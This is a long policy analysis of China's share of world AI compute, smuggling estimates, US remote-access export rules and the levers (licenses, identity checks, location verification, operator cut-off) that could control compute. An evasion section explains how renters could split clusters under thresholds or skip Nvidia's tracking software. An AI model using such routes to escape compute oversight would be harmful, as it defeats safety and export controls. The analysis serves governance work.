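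Ascend chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor. The US restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024, so Huawei has to rely on stockpiles and on Chinese memory makers that entered the market late. If SMIC can supply enough dies, memory could well limit Huawei's output.

Rated speed probably overstates how much useful work these chips do. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Training on Chinese chips is possible but costs more. Epoch AI doesn't quantify the lost performance, but if Ascends did only half as much useful work as their rating implies, China's share without smuggled chips would fall from just over 5% to just under 4%.

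### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China in 2024 and 2025, with a median of 660,000. It combined two estimates, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on chips on sale in China.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that:

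- US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a front company. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100e. The indictment specifically claims that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025, although prosecutors appear to believe that at least half of the total did.
- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100e. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025.

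The remaining cases are much smaller. One involved a college student with six chips.

Epoch AI then adjusts the total in both directions. Some allegations may be false, and some chips may never have reached China, but other smugglers haven't been caught. In simplified form:

smuggled compute ≈ compute that reached China in known cases × accuracy of reports ÷ share of smuggling detected

Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, along with all the chips in the smaller cases. That makes about 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median assumptions are that reports are 80% accurate and that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling:

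191,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000. The detection rate matters most, and it is largely a guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators detected only 10% of smuggling, the same calculation would give 1.5 million H100e. At 80%, it would give 191,000. (Epoch AI uses 80% as the top of its range in the main text and 60% in a note.)

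The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by how many chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors for that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It allows for larger sales during the H20 ban in 2025, when smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips in about three months, according to the Financial Times. It also adds chips that users import without going through a vendor. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

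The combined estimate has a narrower range than either estimate alone. That would be reasonable if their errors were unrelated, but both include some of the same cases, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

Other estimates are similar but don't provide much independent support. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved around 140,000 chips in 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst later used that figure to estimate 452,000 H100e through 2025. Epoch AI also based its vendor model on the CNAS work. Epoch's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch assumes smugglers moved more Blackwell chips.

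### Nvidia's legal sales in 2026

Chinese companies needed approval from both Washington and Beijing to import Nvidia's better chips in 2026. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, an older chip with about the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the change into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which called for case-by-case review of applications.

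The rule limits Nvidia's H200 shipments to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register text. Chinese buyers must also screen their customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that the chips had to undergo independent testing in the US and were subject to a 25% tariff.

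US approval for H200 sales to China was easier to get than Chinese approval. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) described plans for a first delivery of 40,000 to 80,000 chips, but Beijing hadn't approved any purchases. In the quarter ending in July 2026, H200 shipments to China still made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Shipments rose the next quarter, when Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, according to NDTV Profit. That was about 2% of its data center revenue.

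Kress announced on November 17 that Nvidia had stopped sending licensed Hopper chips to China, but did not explain why. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes a CSET researcher who thinks China had already been refusing most deliveries.

CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports, citing two unnamed people, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, which is more compute than China had officially bought from Nvidia in the previous four years. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show no more than $3.3 billion in sales over the two quarters. At $25,000 each, the price in two of Epoch AI's smuggling cases, 600,000 chips would have cost $15 billion. Perhaps Nvidia hasn't recorded revenue for most of the stockpile, other sellers supplied part of it, or the 600,000 figure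 is wrong.

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that US rules allow, for over $35 billion. In mainland China, the asking price for a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000. Chinese companies would probably not pay such prices if Huawei could meet their needs.

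### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy advanced Nvidia chips could still rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as companies there built data centers to serve Chinese customers. ByteDance also rents AI compute from Oracle. Epoch AI's 5% figure doesn't include these rentals because it counts chips by owner.

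The law on these rentals was unclear for years. A 2023 rule restricted exports of chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't specify whether that covered renting out their computing power. BIS had earlier advised that export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sent the customer no hardware, software or technology. In guidance dated May 31, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed licenses to supply Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, but it didn't tell legitimate data center operators to stop what they were doing.

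BIS released its new rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the license requirement applies when a supplier knows that a data center will serve Chinese companies above a set threshold. It also covers companies from Macau and from countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. Operators that already have such customers must get a license by February 17, 2027, to keep serving them.

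The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 750. A cluster that size would take almost three years to train GPT-4 at the speed assumed earlier, but it could easily run finished models for many users. The limit applies to each data center or group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might be able to stay under it by renting small clusters at unconnected sites.

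The rule is broader than an ordinary export control. It covers chips already installed abroad if their operator later starts serving Chinese customers. It also applies when a Chinese customer rents through an intermediary, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that it covers the use of rented compute to train models for Chinese companies. Suppliers have to ask foreign data centers who their customers are. If a data center can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, which could matter a great deal to a company like ByteDance.

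The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has an American parent company and the supplier files monthly reports.

Chinese companies could probably rent advanced chips abroad legally before the rule, but now they need a license, at least above the threshold. BIS argues that the rentals were illegal all along. But it had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. Anyone who challenges the rule in court could argue that BIS wouldn't have needed the bill if it already had that authority. The House passed a remote access bill, but it hasn't become law.

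The rule also faces opposition from China, which threatened countermeasures the day after the rule's release, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips.

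Investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rules could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. That is 10% to 14% of a year's data center revenue at the October 2026 pace, which suggests that data centers serving Chinese customers had become a very large market. Kress expected no overall loss because other customers were waiting for the chips.

### China's share with smuggled chips included

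Epoch AI's world total of 20 million H100e already includes smuggled Nvidia chips, so counting them as Chinese raises China's share without changing the total. The top-five share doesn't change either, because Epoch AI assumes smugglers got the chips from server makers and smaller cloud companies.

| Million H100e, end of 2025 | Low case | Median | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Nvidia purchases | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
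| Huawei and AMD | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Smuggled | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| **Total in China** | **1.4** | **1.8** | **2.7** |
| **Share of world total** | **7%** | **9%** | **13.5%** |

In the median case, all Chinese companies together had less compute than Meta. In the high case, they had slightly more than Amazon, and most of their compute was smuggled.

Rented chips raise the amount of compute that Chinese companies can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts them and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e (1.8 million to 4.8 million), or 14% of the world's compute (9% to 24%). Subtracting ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips and Epoch AI's estimates of the other non-rented chips leaves about 1.2 million H100e for rentals. That figure is very rough, because ChinaTalk may estimate higher domestic production than Epoch AI does, which would leave less for rentals.

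China's share probably fell again in 2026. If the world's stock reaches 50 million H100e by the end of the year, Chinese companies would have to add about 2.6 million to keep their 9% share in the median case. Nvidia's reported H200 sales would provide only about 130,000 of those, assuming $25,000 each. Even if the whole Hong Kong stockpile were released, Huawei, smugglers and other suppliers would have to provide about 2 million, nearly twice what Huawei and smugglers probably supplied in 2025. The 3 million graphics cards could narrow the gap by 600,000 H100e if each were a fifth as fast as an H100.

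### Who can find the chips and stop them

| Part of China's compute | Who can locate it | Who can stop a workload |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | Operator, Huawei's sales staff, Chinese authorities | Operator, Beijing |
| Official imports | Operator, Nvidia (at least the buyer), both governments to some extent | Operator, Beijing |
| Smuggled chips | Operator, the seller, possibly Beijing | Operator, or Beijing if it can find them |
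| Chips rented abroad | Operator, host government, US authorities through the operator or supplier | Operator, host government, US government through licenses |

The US government knows the least about China's domestic chips. No American company needs to be involved in selling or installing Huawei's Ascend chips, so US officials may have no sales records or licenses to examine. They can try to limit how many Huawei makes, but they have no legal means of stopping a chip once it is running.

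The US knows more about official imports because an H200 license identifies the buyer. A buyer that broke the screening rules could lose access to future shipments, but that threat was never very strong while Beijing was refusing most of the chips, and it became weaker when Nvidia stopped shipping them. The US still can't inspect a Chinese data center without China's permission, and nothing suggests that it can switch off the chips remotely.

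Smuggled chips are hard for American authorities to trace, even when Nvidia has had a chance to look. One case in Epoch AI's list was a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, which was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia's staff. But they came to check that the equipment had been installed properly. Counting chips works better. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites revealed the 50,000 missing chips, although not where they had gone.

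Chinese officials could probably find many of these chips at least as easily as foreign reporters did, because selling them is legal in China and vendors advertise. It is unclear whether the officials have tried.

Rented chips are the easiest for outsiders to control. An operator in Malaysia can close a Chinese customer's account, and the Malaysian government can inspect the site. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Beijing can order the Chinese company to stop using the chips, but it can't force the operator to keep providing them.

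The new US rule could shrink this part of China's compute. If rentals become harder to get, Chinese companies will have more reason to buy smuggled chips, as they did when the US restricted the H20 in 2025. US officials can ask a cloud company in Singapore what a Chinese customer is using, but they may have nobody to ask if that customer switches to smuggled chips in China.

### Beijing's control over its own companies

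Chinese authorities have shown that they can decide which chips large companies buy. In December 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reportedly called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials asked how many H200s the companies wanted and what they would use them for, and considered making imports conditional on also buying Chinese chips.

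The Information reported that by July 2026 Chinese officials had told companies they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Beijing wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. This goes further than licensing imports, because Beijing is trying to influence which chips private data centers use for training and which for inference.

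Even so, Beijing doesn't fully control what enters the country. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes while officials withheld approval for large shipments. Some buyers apparently evaded China's restrictions much as others had evaded America's.

Much less is known about how closely Beijing watches chips once they are running. It could order a company such as Alibaba to stop a workload, and Alibaba would have little choice but to obey, but officials would first have to learn of the workload, either on their own or from Alibaba. The public evidence covers imports and purchases, and doesn't establish whether any Chinese agency has a complete list of AI data centers, sees what they are computing, or could shut down one customer's job without the operator's help.

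## Which laws and technical measures reach which chips?

US law controls where advanced AI chips go and whether Chinese companies can use large numbers of them abroad, but it has far less effect on what anyone else computes. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union appears to require cloud companies to report when a customer starts a large training run, and China has published no such rule. Many operators could detect and stop such a run, but they would usually be acting under their own contracts.

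### The cloud provider as an intermediary

In 2024, Heim and colleagues made the first full case for regulating AI through the companies that supply compute. A developer without chips has to rent them, so a regulator can reach many developers through a few providers. The paper gives those providers four roles:

- As securers, they protect data centers and the models stored there from theft and sabotage.
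- As record keepers, they note who rents large amounts of compute and make that information available to governments.
- As verifiers, they check who customers are and whether their activity fits the rules.
- As enforcers, they restrict or end service when a customer breaks those rules.

The later roles depend on the earlier ones. An operator can't refuse a banned customer without knowing who the customer is, and can't enforce a limit on training without counting the compute used.

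The paper's case study was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, under which the US was starting to require records from compute providers. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Since then, the US has adopted the record-keeping and verification roles mainly to keep Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad. The EU has adopted part of the security role through its NIS2 directive, which sets cybersecurity and incident-reporting duties for cloud and data center companies, whether or not they handle AI.

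### Export licenses

A company that needs a license to ship a chip applies to BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, which can refuse the license or attach conditions to it. BIS also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan can need a US license even if it never passes through the United States.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have extended licensing to the whole world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes exemptions for 18 allies and limits on chip imports by many other countries. A buyer could also receive up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license.

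Under the rule, large cloud companies from the US and certain allied countries could have applied for approval to build almost anywhere. They would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the US and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one other country. A company with a million chips could have installed 70,000 in India, while a new neocloud with 10,000 could have installed only 700. The rule would have slowed the spread of compute abroad and favored companies that already had a lot of it.

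Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, and accounts often give that as the date of rescission. The text remained in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it. In March 2026, Commerce proposed a tiered licensing system but withdrew it a little over a week later after the AI industry objected, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

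The November rule replaced worldwide licensing with controls on particular countries and uses. A buyer in Germany or Japan generally needs no license unless its data center will provide a lot of compute to companies from China or another restricted country. Besides the separate terms for the Gulf, the rule requires licenses for Malaysia and four other countries, except for American-owned recipients whose suppliers file monthly reports. According to National Law Review, these reports must list the parent companies, the final destination, and the model and number of chips.

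The rule also covers later changes of use, so suppliers must warn buyers that they will need permission before providing restricted access. But BIS has little direct power over a foreign data center that ignores the requirement. The stated consequence for existing services that miss the licensing deadline is "future export restrictions", which would have little effect on an operator that already had all the chips it wanted.

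The legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't identify which existing prohibition those licenses would lift. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

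Congress may settle whether export controls cover remote use of chips. The House voted 369–22 in January for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licenses for remote use as well as shipments, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate hasn't passed it. Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, also covers remote access and would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet passed that defense bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

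### Identity checks on cloud customers

The US has no general rule requiring cloud companies to verify who rents their AI chips. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed one that would have made American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce appears never to have issued a final version, and the AI reporting part relied on the executive order that Trump revoked. Providers still have a reason to screen customers' names, because sanctions law bars them from serving people or companies on the government's sanctions lists.

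For data centers abroad, the November rule relies on the questions that chip suppliers must ask, including whether anyone in China owns or controls a data center's customers. If a supplier ships without evidence that satisfactorily answers this, the law presumes that it knew about a prohibited use.

This system can identify a Chinese company behind a Singaporean subsidiary if the paperwork is accurate, but it does not require anyone to find out whether a Canadian customer with no ties to China plans to build malware.

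China's counterterrorism law requires internet companies to verify their customers' identities, and its cybersecurity law requires network operators to give the police technical help. A Chinese cloud company therefore has a general duty to identify its customers that an American company renting out chips in Virginia doesn't have. The EU has no comparable identity rule for people who rent AI chips.

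### Reporting large training runs and clusters

Until it was revoked, Biden's executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or expecting to meet it. A California law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires the largest of these developers to publish their safety plans.

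These duties fall on the developer, so they work poorly against someone who wants to hide. If the cloud company also had to report, a regulator could compare two accounts of the same training run. California's legislature took that approach in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. It would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers renting enough compute to train a very large model, keep records on them and be able to shut their work down.

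Data centers in Europe with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use to governments each year. At about 1,250 watts per H100, the figure implied earlier, a hall with 400 H100s would qualify. Officials can use the reports to help find a cluster, but not to learn who is using it or what for.

### Monitoring and cut-off by the operator

Training and serving a model usually leave different traces. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data continually and stay busy for days or weeks. When a company serves a finished model, activity tends to rise and fall with the number of users. An operator can also estimate how much compute a customer has used:

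operations = number of chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved

The operator knows the first three from its own records and can estimate the last from power use, without reading the customer's code or data.

The same operator can close an account or stop the machines, but US and EU law impose no general duty on it to watch for dangerous training or stop it. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it, but it would need another legal basis to make a cloud company cut off the developer's access to chips.

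### Location checks

Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The customer installs a program that reads data about the chips in its servers and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also use cryptography to check that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration.

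The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. It also plans to visit customers after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't announced any penalties for those that don't comply.

One way to verify a location is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

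maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply after one millisecond puts the chip within roughly 100 kilometers by fiber. A smuggler can add delay to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and answers from another machine.

CSET estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That could distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, but not two data centers in the same city. The checks also can't show whether someone in Shanghai is renting a chip in Kuala Lumpur.

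The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported chips. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026 and is due to go into the defense bill. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes mandatory location verification, but ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version doesn't force companies to add location tracking or a remote off switch.

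The committee text of the Chip Security Act, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether chips have gone to a prohibited country, but it lets Commerce choose the mechanism. Commerce could require location signals or settle for periodic inspections. It would have up to a year to impose the requirement, which might therefore not apply until the end of 2027. Chips already abroad by then would be exempt unless someone moved or resold them. At the growth rate assumed earlier, the world could have the equivalent of about 100 million H100s by that date, though many of those chips would be in the United States, where the act wouldn't apply.

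### What the chipmaker can withhold

Nvidia can refuse to sell a customer more chips and can stop providing software updates, repairs and technical help, but neither step stops a workload that is already running. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches, and no public evidence contradicts this.

ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* cites a CNBC report that Nvidia already had its own condition: it would refuse to sell to customers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. That limit matches BIS's reading of an older rule, under which chips count as exported for a Chinese company if that company uses more than half of a data center's compute. The new threshold is much stricter at large sites. In a data center with 100,000 H100s, a Chinese customer could use 50,000 before reaching the older limit but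 only 757 before passing the new one. Nvidia has since said it will apply the new rule worldwide.

### Levers and holders

The table is current as of early December 2026. "In force" means a binding rule applies or someone already uses the measure. "Possible" means someone could use it or has proposed it, and "absent" means no outsider has a practical way to use it. The hyperscaler and the lab are American companies with their chips in the United States, while the neocloud is foreign.

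| Lever | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | Lab with its own chips | Sovereign site | Gulf site | Chinese firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export license | Absent: the chips stay in the US | In force: depends on its country and customers | Absent: the chips stay in the US | Possible: Commerce can add countries | In force: UAE approved list, Saudi licenses | In force for US chips; absent for Huawei's |
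| Identity checks | Possible: the US rule is only a proposal | In force: chip suppliers must ask for them | Absent: the lab is its own customer | In force: suppliers must ask, and public centers vet users | In force: suppliers must ask for them | In force: Chinese law requires them |
| Reporting of large runs | Absent: existing duties fall on developers | Absent: existing duties fall on developers | In force: EU notice above 10²⁵ operations | Possible: the government can make it a condition of funding | Possible: a US license can require it | Possible: Beijing could order it |
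| Monitoring and cut-off | In force: the operator controls accounts | In force: weaker if a tenant manages a whole cluster | Absent: no separate operator | In force at public centers: staff control jobs | Possible: Oracle could do it at Stargate UAE | In force: the operator controls accounts |
| Location checks | Possible: Nvidia's tool is optional | Possible: Nvidia's requirement has no start date | Possible: Nvidia's tool is optional | Possible: the Chip Security Act would cover new imports | Possible: the Chip Security Act would cover new imports | Absent for Huawei and most smuggled chips |
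| Chipmaker's support | Possible for Nvidia chips; absent for Google's TPUs | Possible: it needs Nvidia's next chips | Possible, unless it designs its own | Possible: most sites use American chips | Possible: the sites use American chips | Possible for official Nvidia chips; absent for Huawei's |

The lab with its own chips has the fewest outside checks. A small foreign neocloud has more legal duties than either the lab or the hyperscaler, because the United States regulates AI chips mostly by controlling exports.

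### Renting 10,000 H100s for a month

Suppose that a customer wants 10,000 H100s for 30 days. At the $4.50 an hour implied by Google's agreement with SpaceX, the rental would cost about $32 million. At 30% of peak speed, the chips would perform:

10,000 × 990 trillion × 0.30 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is nearly 40% of the estimated training compute for GPT-4. The run would be below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, but a customer that reached 40% of peak speed would just exceed it. Both Biden's order and California's law set a threshold of 10²⁶, far above the run's total. The cluster would also have been below the order's reporting threshold for clusters, since 10,000 H100s have a peak of about 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations per second.

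The customer first asks an American hyperscaler with a data center in Virginia. An order this large would normally involve sales staff, a contract and a credit check, so the hyperscaler would know the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates. If the customer is a Canadian developer that isn't under sanctions, no one has to report the rental to a government. The developer would have to notify the European Commission only if its model passed the EU's threshold and it planned to sell the model in the EU.

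Suppose the customer is a subsidiary of a Chinese company. The November rule still doesn't apply by its terms, because chips in Virginia haven't been exported, as National Law Review points out. The hyperscaler might refuse anyway, and sanctions or other controls could forbid the deal if the company were on a blacklist or working for China's military. If the hyperscaler offered chips in Germany, it would need a license, because the rental would come to 158 million units of total processing performance, 13 times the threshold, and American operators abroad get no exemption.

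Next, the Canadian developer goes to a small Malaysian neocloud that already has 10,000 H100s. The neocloud could rent to it without reporting anything to Washington. To buy more chips, though, the neocloud would need a US license, and the supplier would ask how it checks its customers. Nvidia might also require it to install Fleet Intelligence, which would show where the chips were but not who was renting them.

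If the Chinese subsidiary were its tenant, the neocloud would need a license before providing the service. A supplier that knew about the plan would also need a license to ship the neocloud more chips. But if the neocloud didn't ask who owned its customer, others might not find out during the month. A supplier might discover the ownership when the neocloud placed its next order. By then, the customer could have finished training and copied the model elsewhere.

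Under Heim and colleagues' proposal, both companies would keep records of the rental, whoever the customer was. A government could set a reporting threshold below 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations to learn about runs of this size. The Malaysian company would still need a reason to comply with an American or European request, so the paper emphasizes international coordination.

### Evasion

A site with 757 H100s is just below the US threshold, so a Chinese customer would have to split an order for 10,000 among 14 unconnected sites to stay under it. Splitting the chips this way would badly hamper a single large training run, but it would matter much less to a company serving many copies of a finished model, because each copy can run on its own.

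A smuggler could evade Nvidia's location-checking program by leaving it off the servers, since the customer installs it. Nvidia or a regulator would then see that chips were missing, which is a reason to investigate but doesn't reveal where they went. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, sensibly argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand.

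The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, also questioned whether tracking would work, and in March called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later makes the infeasibility claim hard to sustain, at least for ordinary commercial customers, but it doesn't prove that the tool can withstand a determined smuggler.

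### Privacy, cost and distrust

Cloud customers may worry that an operator will inspect their models or business data. Heim and colleagues reply that regulators can start with information the operator already has. Fleet Intelligence also limits what it collects, because its program only reads data and customers can examine its source code. But a foreign neocloud would still be sending information about its fleet to an American company, partly for use in US government audits.

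Checking a customer adds proportionally more to the price of a small rental than a large one. A $50,000 investigation would add less than 0.2% to the $32 million rental above, but would be unreasonable for someone renting eight chips for a weekend. Thresholds solve much of that problem, but they don't remove the fixed cost of learning the rules and keeping records, which a hyperscaler can spread over far more customers than a small neocloud can. Crowell & Moring expects the proposed remote-access law to disrupt cloud companies' compliance work, which for nearly twenty years has been based on the assumption that renting out computing power isn't an export.

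Foreign buyers may also fear that if the US government can locate a chip, it can switch it off. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. Confirming which country a chip is in doesn't require a shutdown mechanism, and the committee's version of the Chip Security Act doesn't demand one. But buyers still have to trust that neither Nvidia nor a later US government will add one through a software update.

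That distrust could push some buyers toward Huawei. For now, few of them could get comparable performance or enough chips from Huawei, and even Chinese companies have been paying high prices for Nvidia hardware. The risk for the United States is greater over several years, because a buyer that moves to Chinese chips no longer depends on American licenses or Nvidia's support for its future purchases.

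## Does a wider spread of holders make the compute base harder to control?

A wider spread of holders makes it harder to stop people from running a dangerous model, though hundreds of small providers already make that difficult. The spread matters less for controlling who trains a new frontier model, because few companies have enough connected chips to train one. It also limits the effects of a single failure, as long as the holders don't all depend on the same tenants and suppliers.

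The argument for keeping compute in few hands has three premises:

1. A dangerous AI system, or a person misusing one, needs a lot of compute.
2. A few known holders have most of the world's compute.
3. Those holders can refuse the user or stop the workload.

If all three were true, a government would need to contact only a few companies to stop a dangerous system, and each new holder would make that harder.

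### How much compute does a dangerous system need?

Training a frontier model takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, at a cost of $490 million. 100,000 H100s would take about 100 days to do this. OpenAI has since used a larger cluster. Its president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. The GPUs were Blackwells, so they amount to at least 250,000 H100 equivalents.

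Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If both rates continued, each new frontier model would need a larger share of the world's chips, and fewer companies could train one even as more companies owned chips.

Running a finished model takes far less. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 480,000 H100e to serve its models and that GPT-5 produced around 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 40 million per H100e. Suppose that an AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself, writes 100 tokens a second without stopping. That is 8.6 million tokens a day, so 1,000 agents would need:

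1,000 × 8.6 million ÷ 40 million ≈ 215 H100e

A larger model might need several times as many chips, but 215 H100e is less than a third of the threshold for the US rule on Chinese remote access. Someone who stole a frontier model could run a sizable group of agents on hardware that many small companies own.

The amount of compute needed is also falling. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. If the number of chips needed fell as fast as the cost, even at the slowest rate, work that takes 10,000 chips now would take about 1,100 in a year and 120 in two years.

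A large holder would still have an advantage over a thief with a few hundred chips. With 480,000 H100e, a company could run more than two million such agents to find and fix the weaknesses the thief's agents were looking for.

### How many holders would a government have to contact?

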